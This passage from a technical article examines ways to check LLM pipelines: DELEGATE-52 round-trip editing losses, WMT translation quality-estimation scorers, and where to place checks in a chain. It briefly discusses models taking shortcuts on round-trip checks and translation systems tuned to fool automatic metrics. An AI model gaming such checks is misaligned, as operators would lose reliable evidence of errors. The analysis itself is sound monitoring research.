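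RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ_{k/2})

where sim is the parser's score, shown below on a scale from 0 to 100. Since each round trip takes two interactions, k is always even. The main experiment ran ten round trips in a row, so it ended with RS@20. Each trip started from the previous trip's result, but the score always compared that result with the original. The edits took turns. After the split and merge, for example, the model might convert the ledger's amounts to euros and back, or change its format.

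### Results after 20 interactions

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models without tools, so each model wrote out the full edited files. The table gives average scores for six of the models. The last column shows the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | RS@2 | RS@10 | RS@20 | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
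| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Progress was fast, though, as the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 are only 16 months apart. Newer models have since replaced the three leaders, and nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for the newer models. Losses are probably smaller now, by an unknown amount.

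Results varied greatly with the kind of document. A model counted as ready for a domain if it still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only domain where most models reached that level, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 domains. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 scored higher on documents with many repeated patterns and lower on natural prose. Its scores averaged 97.3 for science and engineering files and 89.9 for everyday documents. An error rate measured on code is therefore a poor estimate for invoices or letters, and each document type needs its own test.

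One round trip is also too short a test for choosing a model. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after the first trip, but nearly 16 points apart at the end. Nor can an operator simply extrapolate from the first trip. If GPT 5.4 had kept 94.3% of the remaining content every time, it would have ended with

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

or about 56%, well below the actual 71.5%. Part of the reason is probably that most environments had fewer than ten edits, so some of them came round again. In a separate experiment with one environment per domain, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating the same edit and its inverse ten times, but 66.9 when it cycled through different edits. Once a document has been through an edit, a repetition of that edit does little further damage. An engineer who tests a chain by running one round trip over and over will therefore underestimate its losses.

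Longer documents and irrelevant files lowered scores, and their effects grew over repeated round trips. In five domains where the researchers could vary the length, GPT 5.4 finished with 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. In the main experiment, its final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8 when they removed the irrelevant files, although the difference after the first trip was only 0.4 points. This is a reason to give each step in a pipeline only the part of a record that it needs. Tests on short samples will also understate the losses on full-length documents.

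Extending the runs to 100 interactions brought GPT 5.4 down to 58.7. The loss slowed but didn't stop, even though the model had already made every edit many times.

### Large drops in a few steps

Most of the damage happened in a few round trips. Drops of 10 points or more accounted for about 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss, 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and up to 97% for the weakest model. Between these failures, the models often returned the document almost intact. The stronger models had large failures later and in fewer trips, but were no better at avoiding small ones.

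Here, even a fairly tolerant check of each version against the previous one would catch most of the loss at the step where it occurs, whereas in a chain that loses 1.5% at every step, such a check would never raise an alarm. Spot checks would work badly, however. If one of ten round trips ruins a document and the operator checks only two of them, the chance of finding the one at fault is just 20%. Comparing the final document with the original would reveal the damage, but by then other steps may have used the damaged version.

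A 10-point threshold is still too coarse for a monitor, because one wrong amount in a ledger of 200 equally weighted entries lowers the score by only half a point.

### Deletion and alteration

Laban and colleagues also separated missing content from wrong content. In 38 of the domains, the parser can count comparable elements, such as ledger entries or ingredients. If the original has n elements and the returned version m, the coverage is

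c = min(m/n, 1)

The total loss in a round trip is 1 − r, where r is the reconstruction score, between 0 and 1. Deletion accounts for 1 − c of this loss, where c is the fraction of entries that come back. Corruption, here meaning content that is present but wrong, accounts for the remaining c − r. For example, if 90 of 100 entries come back and the score is 0.75, deletion accounts for 0.10 and corruption for 0.15.

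For the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, 70% to 73% of the loss was deletion, compared with 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. This method can miss deletions. If a model drops five entries and invents five others, coverage is still full, and the whole loss counts as corruption. A second analysis, which labelled individual failures by type, found a much smaller difference between models. Deletion made up 28% of the labelled failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o. Both analyses found a smaller share of deletion for Claude 4.6 Opus than for GPT 4o, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

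A monitor can detect most deletions with little computation by counting entries before and after a step. After an upgrade to a stronger model, this check will probably raise fewer alarms, and more of the remaining errors will be wrong values in a file that looks complete. Fewer alarms are therefore poor evidence that the output is right, so the monitor also has to compare the values entry by entry.

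### Why basic tools did not help

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python scripts. All four did worse than without tools, even though they could leave the irrelevant files unopened. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without, and GPT 4.1 scored 40.4 with tools and 49.5 without. Software that edits a file directly could still, in principle, avoid many of these errors, because it doesn't have to rewrite the parts that should stay the same.

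This is partly because the models had no command for replacing a single passage, so they had to write a script or produce the whole file again. GPT 4.1 used scripts for only 10% of its edits, and GPT 5.4 for 45%. The researchers had also excluded tasks that a short program could solve alone, and most of the remaining tasks rearrange much of the document.

The result is therefore weak evidence about steps that should change only one field. For such a step, a program can replace the field and then compare the two files line by line. Any difference outside that field is an error, and the program can find it without a language model or a round trip.

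### Do the models really attempt the edits?

A model that ignored the forward instruction and returned the ledger unchanged would get a perfect score. To check how often models took such shortcuts, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps, deliberately sampled to range from perfect reconstructions to ruined documents. The models attempted the edit fully or in part in 93.8% of the steps. In only 3.0% did they return the input unchanged, produce almost nothing or write unrelated text. Even among steps that scored below 20, they attempted 82.3% of the edits, so the low scores mostly reflect failed attempts rather than refusals. GPT 5.4 was also one of the tested models, but it only had to judge whether a model had tried, which is easier than judging whether the result was right.

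Partial attempts are a bigger concern. They made up 16.7% of all steps, and 9.5% of the steps in round trips that scored 98 or more. For example, a model might move the travel entries to their own file but leave all the others together. This makes the merge easier than it should be, so the score overstates the model's ability. However, partial attempts were about twice as common in trips with low and middling scores, so they rarely seem to lead to a perfect score. They probably inflate scores only modestly overall.

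Shortcuts could become more common if developers trained models to maximise round-trip scores. Allamanis and colleagues point out that a model could learn to recite the code instead of describing it, then copy it back. In DELEGATE-52, the edits must transform the document rather than add to it, and the instructions leave out that another step will undo the change. The same precaution makes sense for anyone who tunes prompts against a round-trip check.

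### Do errors survive the return?

The method also assumes that an error in the forward step is still visible after the inverse step, but intermediate versions with different content can lead to the same reconstruction. In the ledger, suppose the model puts the train tickets in the events file but leaves the word "Travel" in the entry. Merging the files in date order returns the exact original, so the score is 100, but a program that adds up the events file gets $517.70 instead of $431.20.

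Laban and colleagues report consistently finding real damage when they inspected low-scoring reconstructions. This is good evidence that low scores are rarely false alarms. It doesn't show how many errors the return step masks, because those errors would be in round trips with high scores.

A third assumption is that the inverse step doesn't cancel an error. Laban and colleagues consider such cancellation very unlikely, because the models' output is partly random. This argument is convincing for a dropped entry or a mistyped amount. It is weaker for systematic mistakes, because the same model carries out both steps and can reverse its own error, as with "eventuell" in translation. A wrong exchange rate would cancel out in the same way unless both instructions stated the correct rate.

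The published figures suggest that some errors disappear in later round trips. For GPT 5.4, the individual drops in score add up to 32.7 points per run on average, but the net loss was only 28.5 points, so later round trips must have recovered about 4 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference is about 3 points. Perhaps a later edit restored a garbled format that the parser couldn't read. Most of the damage lasted, so the recovery barely affects the ranking of models.

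### Finding the step at fault

Somers's objection to round-trip translation applies here too, because a low score doesn't show which of the two steps failed. DELEGATE-52 can only measure the loss once per round trip. In a pipeline, the operator also has the intermediate files and can often test them without a model. After the split, the two ledger files should contain three entries totaling $517.70. If the total is $486.50, the forward step lost the name badges. If the split files are complete and only the merged ledger is wrong, the forward output may well be fine and the low score a false alarm.

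Checking that the totals match would not reveal the misfiled train tickets, but a program can also compare each entry's label with the file that contains it. For structured records, simple checks like these catch some of the errors that a round trip hides and show which step needs correcting.

### Bookkeeping for steps that lose information

Many useful steps have no inverse. Even the ledger example isn't fully reversible. Two of the entries have the same date, so merging the files by date doesn't recover whether the train tickets or the name badges came first. For many of the edits in DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues solve such problems with a bookkeeping file. When an edit reorders a document's sections, for example, the forward instruction includes saving the old order in "original_order.csv", which the model reads in the inverse step.

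The bookkeeping file should contain only what the step removes on purpose. If it contained more, the inverse step could use the extra information to repair real losses, which would raise the score, just as a back-translator could if it saw the customer's complaint. A mistake in the bookkeeping file lowers the score even when the main document is right.

Summaries are poorly suited to round-trip tests. A file with every omitted detail would make a summary reversible, but the test would then mostly measure how well the model had kept that file. Instructions such as "improve the writing style" are also unsuitable, because many different originals could have led to the same result. DELEGATE-52 therefore covers precise edits with a single correct inverse and leaves out open-ended writing and tasks such as planning and communication.

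### Microsoft's clarification

The title *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* suggests a broader conclusion than the experiment supports. The researchers addressed this in May 2026 in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describing DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for long chains of edits with little human checking, not a measure of models' overall ability, task success or user satisfaction. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and below 1% on average for Python.

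The score measures whether content was preserved, which can differ from whether the task was completed. The misfiled train tickets would get a perfect score although the split was wrong, while a ledger with a few damaged entries might still be good enough for a rough budget. Microsoft also stresses that the tools in the experiment were simple, and that production systems can reduce the losses with verification loops, specialised tools and human oversight. This is plausible, especially since so much of the damage occurs in a few large failures that a check could catch. But the clarification includes no measurements of how much such systems help. An operator could measure this by running various reversible edits on the company's own documents, with and without the safeguards.

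## Quality estimation without a reference

In quality estimation (QE), a model reads the input and output of a single step and predicts how good the output is, without a trusted correct version for comparison. In the refund chain, the model would compare "did not receive the second parcel" with the German sentence that goes to the payments department. This avoids two problems with round trips, which only work for steps that have an inverse and don't show which of the two conversions failed when the result is bad.

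Quality estimation (QE) can expose errors that a round trip hides. For example, a QE model that reads the German might detect the literal translation of "your courier dropped the ball". QE also removes the second translator, whose mistakes caused all the false alarms in the earlier calculation. However, the QE model has to be good at both languages, while the judge of a round trip needs only one.

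Most of the evidence comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a competition for QE models and other automatic scorers.

### What the scores measure

Developers train and test QE models on human ratings. In a direct assessment, a rater reads a translation and gives it a number, usually from 0 to 100. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), the rater instead marks every error, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give the general rule as 1 point off for a minor error and 5 for a major one. *REBEAL* (2026) lists two further weights, which make the score

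MQM = −(25a + 5b + c + 0.1d)

Here a is the number of passages that don't translate the source at all, b is the number of major errors, c is the number of minor errors not involving punctuation, and d is the number of minor punctuation errors.

Error span annotation (ESA) combines the two approaches. The rater marks each faulty span of text as a minor or major error, then sets a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect").

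None of these scores measures R, the content the refund chain must preserve. If the German drops "zweite" ("second"), an MQM rater would probably mark one major error and deduct 5 points. Five clumsy phrases would lead to the same deduction, although the payments department would still have all the facts. An operator therefore can't tell from a score of −5 whether the refund is at risk.

People also disagree about quality. For *Hy-MT3*, a report on Tencent's translation models, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. TransRubric, the team's own LLM judge, varied by only 3.3 points over ten runs. That comparison makes the judge look better than it should, because repeated runs measure only its consistency.

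A fairer test was to pick the better of two translations. TransRubric agreed with a standard set by translation experts 59.9% of the time, while the annotators averaged 54.7% and the best of them reached 61.3%. A difference of a few points between the scores of two individual translations therefore means little, whether a person or a model scored them.

### Encoders, fine-tuned language models and prompted judges

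CometKiwi, from 2022, is an encoder, a language model that turns text into vectors instead of writing new text. It processes the source and the translation together, so its vectors for "das Paket" can depend on the words "the second parcel" in the English. The cosine similarity of two embeddings lacks this advantage. A small final layer then converts the vectors into one number. Developers typically train such a model f on N rated translations by minimising

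(1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − hᵢ)²

where xᵢ is a source text, yᵢ its translation and hᵢ the human score. CometKiwi learned from direct assessments of translations from earlier WMT competitions.

In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska and colleagues (2025) built two models from Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model. For MetricX-25, they turned the 12-billion-parameter version into an encoder that outputs a score. They first trained it on direct assessments, normalised to a common scale, and then on a mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores. Each training example includes a label for the type of score, so one model can predict both. The second model, GemSpanEval, writes out the faulty phrases with some of the surrounding words. If "Paket" occurs twice in a complaint, these words identify which occurrence is wrong.

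A prompted judge needs no training on ratings. The best-known example is GEMBA, a series of prompts for general language models. In the version based on MQM, the model lists the errors and their severity, and a program calculates the score from the list. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) uses a similar design with GPT-4.1 mini. The model makes three passes over each translation, and a program merges the results into one list with each error's position, severity and category. The positions are useful in a monitor because an alarm then includes the suspect phrase, so a clerk doesn't have to search the whole complaint.

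Listing errors takes time and tokens, though, and may not be necessary. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, tried six main prompting strategies and chose to have GPT-5.4 return only a score, without an error list or justification. They sent up to 20 passages per request to save tokens. Even so, scoring the whole WMT26 test set took 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens.

Quality estimation can also be done without human ratings. UvA-MT, a WMT25 entry, scored each translation by the average probability that a language model assigned to its words. It placed near last at ranking translation systems. One reason may be that a probable sentence can still be a wrong translation. For example, "hat das Paket nicht erhalten" ("has not received the parcel") is ordinary German even if the customer is missing only one of two parcels.

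### WMT25: better at ranking systems than at judging passages

Lavie and colleagues tested 48 scorers on 16 language pairs, using output from around 20 translation systems per pair. For whole systems, they measured how often a scorer agreed with the human raters on which of two systems was better, taking into account the certainty of each judgment. For segments, which were passages of several sentences, they measured how often a scorer ranked two translations of the same passage as the raters did, counting a tie as a third possible ranking.

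The table shows average results for the 14 language pairs with a reference translation. YiSi-1 compares the token vectors of the translation with those of the reference, and chrF counts the character sequences that the two texts share.

| Scorer | What it compares the translation with | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
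| GEMBA-v2 | Source | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Source | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Sentinel-cand | Nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | Source | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Language models were best at ranking systems, but the older reference-based metrics were best at scoring segments. The segment results matter more here because a monitor has to judge single outputs. It can't use YiSi-1 or chrF, because a live chain has no professional translation to use as a reference. The best reference-free scorers were only slightly behind on segments, but they were not very accurate either.

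Another entry, Sentinel-src, helps estimate how far these figures are above chance. It scores only the source text, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score and always predicts a tie. It was right 19.3% of the time, so the human raters must have tied about 19% of the pairs. A scorer that ordered every pair at random would get half of the others right, or about 40% overall. GEMBA-v2's 53% is better, but it still means that nearly half of its verdicts were wrong.

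Claude 4's 35% is worse than random ordering, although the model was among the best at ranking systems. It probably gave many translations of different quality the same round number. Each tie counts as an error when comparing two passages, but the scores can still average out correctly over a whole system. If so, the weakness is partly due to the models' coarse scoring rather than their ability to recognise a bad translation. Lavie and colleagues call the older metrics' strong segment results surprising and suggest possible causes, including the difficult source texts, the longer segments and the wider range of languages.

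Sentinel-cand's result is more worrying for monitors that use trained encoders, because it beat CometKiwi on both measures without access to the source. A scorer that doesn't use the source can recognise broken German, but it can't detect that a fluent German sentence leaves out the second parcel. The challenge sets, which researchers designed to reveal weaknesses in the scorers, also showed that fluent text could still get high scores when it had nothing to do with the source.

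An operator can test for this by pairing some good translations with the wrong complaints. If the scores hardly fall, they mostly reflect style.

### Finding the errors and the failures

The second WMT25 task was to mark the exact words that were wrong. Lavie and colleagues scored the entries with F1, which combines precision and recall, and gave half credit for marking the right words with the wrong severity. All the entries used language models. They performed well below human annotators, and their results varied greatly between languages.

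Newer systems still have this problem, at least in languages with less training text. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system that marks errors in translations between English and Arabic dialects. In tests, 51.7% of the spans it marked matched none of the errors that people had marked, and it missed 33.7% of those errors. The system was better at classifying errors than finding them, and named the right category for 75% of the errors it found.

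*Enemray* (2026) tested five models on 274 translations from English into Hassaniya, the Arabic dialect of Mauritania. Every translation contained at least one error, so any translation a model reported as error-free was a miss.

| Model | Reported as error-free | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 227 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 174 | 64% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 79 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60 | 22% |
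| Enemray | 19 | 7% |

Enemray is a version of Gemma with extra training on Hassaniya, which evidently changed its behaviour greatly. But the test set contained no good translations, so it can't show how many false alarms each model would raise.

Scorers can also overlook complete failures. In WMT25, some systems translated into Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of the required Cyrillic, or wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each scorer identified translations that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100, using the best threshold for that scorer. For Serbian, F1 was 86% for a second human rater, 73% for Claude 4, 55% for CometKiwi and 29% for GEMBA-v2. An alarm would do worse in practice, because its operator would have to choose the threshold without knowing the human scores.

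The results for Egyptian Arabic overstate how well the scorers detect failures. Many scorers got exactly 76%, and so did Sentinel-src, which never reads the translation. They probably flagged every translation, which scores well when most of the translations are failures. The second human rater reached 98%.

For Serbian, a few lines of code could detect the wrong alphabet with near certainty, so a QE score is a poor substitute for simple checks on an output's alphabet, language or length.

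### The WMT26 results

Lavie and colleagues published the next year's results in October 2026, under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Zheng and colleagues reproduce some of these results for the eight priority language pairs. A new segment measure takes pairs of translations and correlates the difference between the scorer's two scores with the difference between the two human scores.

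| Scorer | What it compares the translation with | Segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Source | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Source | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Reference | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| GEMBA-poly, with Llama 3.3 70B | Source | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi | Source | 0.426 | 0.724 |

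Here, language models without a reference led on segments as well as systems, so the main finding of 2025 against them no longer holds. Newer models are one likely reason, but there may be others. The new measure doesn't treat ties as a separate verdict, so a scorer that gives round numbers is penalized less. The references also changed. According to WMT26 (2026), they were corrected machine translations or synthetically generated, whereas professionals had translated the 2025 references from scratch. The two competitions also covered different languages, which makes these effects hard to separate.

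The choice of model seems to matter more than the wording of the prompt. Zheng and colleagues ran TransRubric, with its detailed checklist of error types, on Gemini 3.6 Flash and reached 0.744 on segments, only 0.008 more than the official entry with the same model. GEMBA-poly, which used an older open model, scored far lower. CometKiwi had the lowest score listed, so a chain that still uses it could probably gain a lot from a newer judge.

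A correlation of 0.736 accounts for about 54% of the variation in the human score differences. Large differences influence the correlation most, and the priority languages included Northern Sámi, which has very little training text and whose translations probably range from good to unusable. The result is therefore better evidence that current judges can separate good translations from bad ones than that they would detect one missing word in an otherwise good sentence.

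Some operators can't send customers' complaints to an outside company's model. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, in *CompactQE*, found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can produce scores, lists of errors and suggested corrections in a single pass. They report that these models agree with human ratings better than traditional neural metrics do, but this result is again for ranking systems.

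### Detecting error-free segments

WMT26 also introduced a task closer to what a monitor does. For each passage, a scorer had to decide without a reference whether the translation was free of errors and therefore ready to publish or use without further checks. A translation counted as error-free only if the human rater gave it at least 85 points out of 100 and marked no error spans.

The organisers chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as the main measure, because they expected one of the two labels to be much more common than the other. If a detector sounds an alarm for a suspected error, let TP be the number of correct alarms, FP the false alarms, FN the missed errors and TN the good outputs that it passes. Then

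MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect detector scores 1, random labels average about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. The score is the same whether "positive" means faulty or error-free.

The refund records discussed earlier show the benefit of the MCC. Of 10,000 records, 100 were corrupt, and the check caught 90 of those but also flagged 495 good ones. It was right about 95% of the records, while a check that never flagged anything would be right about 99%. The MCC is nevertheless higher for the real check, at 0.36, than for one that flags nothing, which scores 0 by convention.

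The MCC also depends on how common errors are. If half the records were corrupt, the same check, with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, would have an MCC of 0.85. A good MCC on a competition's test set therefore doesn't carry over to a chain where errors are rare. The operator needs to combine the check's recall and false-alarm rate with the chain's own error rate.

The task's definition of an error is also much broader than R. It includes faults of style and register, so a clumsy translation that preserves every fact counts as faulty. In a payment chain, an alarm for that translation would waste a clerk's time. *How Small Can You Go?* tests small models on detecting whether an English–German translation contains an error that alters the meaning. This narrower target suits the refund chain better.

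Many QE models output a score, so someone has to choose the threshold that turns it into a yes or no. Garland and Berger used data from earlier competitions to plot the MCC of their candidate scorers against the threshold. For some scorers, the MCC had a high but narrow peak, so a small shift in the threshold lowered it sharply. Garland and Berger preferred a scorer with a lower but broader peak, because the human raters in 2026 used a new procedure and the best threshold might have moved. The same choice makes sense for a live chain, where replacing a model at an earlier step can shift all the scores.

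### Why one threshold does not fit all texts

Length can shift the scores even if the quality stays the same. An MQM score is a sum, so a long complaint with one minor error per paragraph loses more points than a short one with only one. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that QE models predict more errors as translations get longer, even when the translations are free of errors. The models also tended to give higher scores to shorter translations of the same text. A fixed threshold would therefore cause more false alarms for customers who write long emails. The bias toward shorter versions is also a risk in the refund chain, where the damaging version is the shorter one.

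Averaging over sentences causes the opposite problem. SEGALE-QE, an entry in WMT25, splits long texts into sentences, matches each to its source sentence and averages the scores. It gives a sentence with no counterpart the maximum penalty of 25 points. In a ten-sentence email, a missing sentence adds 2.5 points to the average penalty, but a single major error adds only 0.5 and would stay well below an alarm threshold of 1. An alarm based on the worst sentence instead of the average would catch both, but it would raise more false alarms on longer texts. If it wrongly flags 2% of good sentences, and the mistakes are independent, it flags about a third of good texts with 20 sentences.

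Scores also differ between languages. *AskQE* (2025) reports scores for translations from English with different kinds of planted changes. The table shows the scores from xCOMET-QE, a model that marks errors and gives an overall score (higher is better).

| Planted change | Severity | Spanish | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Minor | 0.926 | 0.910 | 0.630 |
| Synonym | Minor | 0.882 | 0.845 | 0.611 |
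| Addition that changes the meaning | Critical | 0.885 | 0.842 | 0.534 |
| Omission | Critical | 0.870 | 0.830 | 0.517 |
| Altered meaning | Critical | 0.712 | 0.573 | 0.491 |

No single threshold works for all three languages. At 0.80, a typical Hindi translation with one spelling mistake would set off the alarm, while a typical Spanish one with a critical omission would pass. A separate threshold for each language would help only partly, because in Spanish a harmless synonym scored almost the same as a critical addition. Dropping "second" is an omission, and omissions scored only slightly below synonyms in Spanish and French. MetricX-QE scores showed the same overlap.

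The low scores for Hindi might partly reflect worse translations. To rule this out, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *XQ-MEval*, designed a dataset of translations of equal quality in different languages. They planted errors in good translations and had people check the errors. For example, the checkers accepted an omission only if it changed the meaning and left the rest of the sentence intact. Liu, Qu and colleagues propose using this dataset to align the scores across languages.

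An operator can adjust each language's scores more reliably with texts of known and equal quality than with ordinary traffic. If the Hindi translations in ordinary traffic really are worse, adjusting the scores so that every language has the same average would hide the difference, and the Hindi alarm would sound too rarely. WMT26 similarly warns participants to check its threshold of 85 before reusing it for scores from other sources.

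### Steps other than translation

The WMT results don't show how well QE works when a step extracts fields from an email or shortens a report. A QE model can learn to treat every omission as an error, because a translation should preserve everything. But a summary leaves things out on purpose, and the refund record keeps only a few facts from the complaint. Training only on rated translations doesn't teach a model like CometKiwi which omissions are allowed. Lavie and colleagues note that trained scorers do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, and a JSON record is much further from the scorers' training data than a new kind of prose is.

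Prompted judges are easier to adapt, because the prompt can state what the output has to contain. WMT26 partly did this by supplying instructions with each text and counting any failure to follow them as an error. For the first step of the refund chain, a judge could receive the customer's email, the record and the four items of R, and report which items are wrong or missing. The judge would still list specific errors, which is the useful part of GEMBA's design, but it would check the chain's own requirements instead of general translation quality.

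The reliability of such a judge is uncertain. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested, most of them small models, missed about two thirds of the changes to scientific claims. Current models may do much better, but a high score on WMT26 does not replace a test on the chain's own records.

Such a test needs records with known errors. Garland and Berger made a crude test for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 passages and damaged half of them by adding or removing random words, changing the punctuation or inserting some of the source text. They concede that this is nowhere near equivalent to real data. Random damage is probably too easy to spot because it tends to break the grammar, while the errors that matter most in the refund chain leave the sentence grammatical. The planted errors should therefore be realistic, and a person should confirm that each one changes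 R.

### When a chain selects outputs by the monitor's score

Developers also use QE scores to improve a chain's output. The translator writes several versions of each complaint, and the chain keeps the highest-scoring one. The same score is then almost useless for flagging errors in that version, because the selection has already removed the errors the score can detect.

Suppose a translator corrupts 10% of its outputs. Half of the corrupt outputs get a clearly low score, and the other half look normal to the scorer. Without selection, an alarm for low scores catches 50% of the corrupt outputs. Now let the translator write four versions, with independent errors, and let the chain keep the one with the highest score. A version with a low score can win only if all four have low scores, which has a probability of 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. In all other cases the winner looks normal. If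 corrupt versions that look normal are as likely to win as good ones, the share of corrupt winners is

0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

The selection nearly halves the share of corrupt outputs, from 10% to 5.3%, but the alarm now catches almost none of those that remain. An operator who watched only the alarms would conclude that the problem had gone away. In practice, a difficult sentence often causes the same error in every version, so a few low scores would remain.

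The same thing happens if the chain repeats a step until its output passes the check, or if developers train the translator to achieve high scores. There is evidence of this in WMT25, where some translation systems had been tuned to automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have been tuned this way, agreement with human rankings rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22 and from 0.681 to 0.747 for MetricX-25-QE. It fell by 0.009 for GPT-4.1 and 0.003 for chrF, which developers are less likely to use as targets, so the change in the set of systems alone doesn't explain the improvement. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) also warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that use QE to choose among their own outputs.

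The Tencent report may contain another example. Zheng and colleagues developed TransRubric to measure their models' progress and to guide development. On the 33 languages of their main test, the largest Hy-MT3 model scored 2.8 to 3.8 points higher on TransRubric than its predecessor, depending on the group of languages. On GEMBA, which they ran with a different model as the judge, the gain was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. We would expect this difference if some of the progress were specific to TransRubric, but the two scales may also respond differently to improvements.

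A chain that selects by one score therefore needs a different scorer for its alarms, preferably one of a different type. In WMT25, three scorers built on the COMET design also matched human judgments more closely once the tuned systems were excluded, so a scorer closely related to the one used for selection probably misses many of the same errors. The original score is still useful if the operator records it for every version before the selection. A fall in the average would show that the translator has got worse, even if the selected versions still score well.

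## Where to place checks in a chain and how to combine them

Every check takes time and money, so an operator has to choose which handoffs in a chain to check and how. *The Hallucination Snowball* compared a check at every handoff with a single check at the end, and concluded that the timing of a check matters more than the method. Its results support checking early, but the final check had little chance of doing well in that comparison.

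### The Hallucination Snowball experiments

The chain had four steps, each with its own instructions for the model. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned these into a short report, and a Reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. After the Researcher's step, a program planted 346 wrong figures across 140 financial questions. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

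In the first experiment, two checkers examined the output of every step. GPT-4o acted as a judge without access to the filings, so it had to rely on plausibility. A program compared the numbers with the correct ones. The table shows the share of planted figures that each detected.

| Output checked | GPT-4o judge | Number matcher | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
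| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both checkers lost the most at the Analyst's step, which converts figures into growth rates and ratios. However, the study gives no false-alarm rate for the judge, and a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

A stronger judge detects more errors, but only up to a point. When five models judged the Researcher's output, their detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5 397B. All four models with results by type of error detected wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts, which often look plausible. A €120 refund looks plausible too, so a judge without access to the order has little basis for flagging it.

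The third experiment used a chain of Gemini 2.5 Flash models and a number-matching program as the check.

| | No check | Final check only | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

### Timing or the power to repair

When a check between two steps found a wrong figure, it added a note with the correction for the next model. The final check could only report an error, because no step came after it. The experiment therefore changed both when the check ran and whether it could lead to a correction, so the results can't show which of these made the difference.

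The final check didn't change the report, so the gap between 60.7% and 58.4% is probably variation between runs. The 0.28-point rise in quality ratings with the final check is probably variation too. Checking every handoff lowered the rating by 0.23 points compared with no check, which is within that variation.

A fairer test would let the final check send the report back for correction. This might work quite well, because the number matcher in the first experiment still found 67.1% of the wrong figures in the Reviewer's output. In the third experiment, at least one of the three checks between steps caught 76.9%. The two experiments used different models and slightly different tolerances, so the comparison is rough, but the gap of about 10 points is much smaller than the 42 points between the two survival rates. However, if an error is corrected late, the chain may have to redo every step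 that used the wrong figure.

The number-matching checks also had the correct figures to compare against, which most pipelines lack. A shop can look up an order's total in its database, but it has no record of which parcel a customer means.

### Why three checks caught little more than one

The study proposes a formula for the share of errors that survive a chain. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares that the three checks miss, then

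s₁ · s₂ · s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

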